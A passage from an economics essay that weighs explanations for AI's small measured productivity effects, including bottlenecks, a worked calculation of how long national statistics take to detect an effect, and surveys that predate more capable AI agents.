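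Moll and Imas (2026) use similar reasoning in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* to argue against forecasts of growth above 10% a year. They expect AI to improve extremely fast, but growth that high would require, among other things, firms to automate work quickly across the whole economy and people to keep spending heavily on whatever is automated. If people spend their extra income on personal care or scarce land instead, growth slows.

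Moll and Imas still regard growth of 4 to 5% a year over the next 10 to 15 years as a reasonable baseline, though they don't call it a forecast. At 4.7% a year, an economy doubles in 15 years. Their argument is therefore compatible with effects far larger than anyone has measured.

The main counterargument is that people will work hardest on removing bottlenecks. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that the Jones and Tonetti model spreads innovation across all tasks, whereas firms have strong reasons to aim it at the bottlenecks. In the insurance example, a company that wanted to sell AI to insurers would start working on the visits, perhaps by having customers film the damage. But some bottlenecks would remain if customers prefer a human or the scarce resource is physical. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* describes conditions under which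 growth stays steady even when firms have automated nearly everything.

If the Baumol effect explains the small measured effects, the industries that use AI most should have fast productivity growth, falling prices and a shrinking share of total spending. The American information sector fits the first two predictions. If the explanation is bottlenecks within firms, there should be longer queues for the work AI can't speed up, and higher pay for the people who do it. If AI's effect is simply small, neither pattern should appear.

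### An effect that really is small

The measured effects may also be small because AI doesn't help very much. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list technologies that fell short of expectations, such as nuclear power, which never became too cheap to meter, and fusion, which has been "twenty years away for sixty years". Early on, a technology that will succeed slowly can look the same as one that will fail.

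The best evidence for a small effect comes from individual workers and firms. The typical Japanese user reports a gain of only 1.5%, Danish records show no effect on pay or hours, and nearly nine in ten executives report no effect on their firm's productivity. Some private gains also come at other firms' expense. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite targeted online advertising and automated trading, two of the most profitable early uses of AI.

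The national statistics are much weaker evidence, because they might not show an effect even if it is real. The following calculation is an illustration, not an estimate for any country. Suppose economists know the exact average rate at which productivity would grow without AI. Actual growth varies around that rate by about one percentage point a year, and each year's variation is independent of the last. From some date, AI adds a fixed amount to each year's growth.

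Economists can average growth over several years so that good and bad luck partly cancel out. The standard error of the average, meaning its typical distance from the truth, is 1 ÷ √n points after n years. By the usual rule, an effect stands out when it is at least twice the standard error. The time required is therefore:

**years needed = (2 × yearly variation ÷ AI's yearly effect)²**

| AI's addition to yearly growth | Years before it stands out |
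|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 100 |
| 0.3 points | about 44 |
| 0.5 points | 16 |
| 1 point | 4 |
| 2 points | 1 |

If AI added 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, economists would need 44 years of national figures to be reasonably sure it had any effect. By then, AI would have raised productivity by about 14%. Even with 44 years of data, chance would keep the estimate below the threshold for detecting an effect about half the time.

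In practice nobody knows the trend. If economists had to estimate it from an equally long period before AI, the wait would double. The wait would be shorter if good years tended to follow bad ones, as they often do after a recession, because the ups and downs would cancel out sooner.

The boom of the 1990s was hard to see at the time, even though growth roughly doubled. According to Daly, the figures available in 1995 and 1996 showed no acceleration, and only later revisions showed that growth had started to accelerate before 1995.

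The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model that divides American history into periods of high and low productivity growth. With data up to the end of 2025, the model puts the probability that the country is in a high-growth period at 57% based on labour productivity but only 21% based on TFP. When the bank's economists ran the model on data only up to 1997, it did not identify the 1990s boom with certainty either.

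National figures can rule out a very large effect, since an extra two percentage points of productivity growth a year would be hard to miss. They can't yet distinguish an effect of 0.3 points from none. Surveys and company records are more useful for detecting an effect that small, provided that people still use the kind of AI those sources describe.

### Surveys of old tools

Most of the surveys cover the AI of 2024 and 2025. Executives surveyed around the end of 2025 were judging the previous three years, when most of the tools were even older.

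AI has improved a great deal since. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time did so on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Fable 5.2, did so on 41.3%.

The change may matter more than the scores suggest. When a chatbot drafts a paragraph, someone still has to fit it into a document, check it and send it on. An agent that delivers a finished project removes several of those steps, including some that are bottlenecks. A client who already buys logos from a freelancer would have to reorganise very little to buy them from an AI.

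In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue instead that people and organisations, more than AI's abilities, will set the pace of AI's effects. They still call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They also see a widening gap between its performance on tasks with a checkable answer and on open-ended ones. A finished logo is easy to judge, but a hospital changing how it cares for patients has to agree on what would count as better.

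The American surveys give their argument some support. The share of working hours that people said AI saved rose only from 2.0% to 2.2% between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, while agents were improving fast. But the surveys ended months before the release of Claude Fable 5.2, and many workers were probably still using ordinary chatbots.

Comparing firms that buy the same new agents could show which explanation is right. If AI's abilities were the main limit, even firms that have changed little else should soon produce more per hour. If Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right, most of the gain will go to firms that have reorganised. No survey has yet covered a full year of work with agents this capable.
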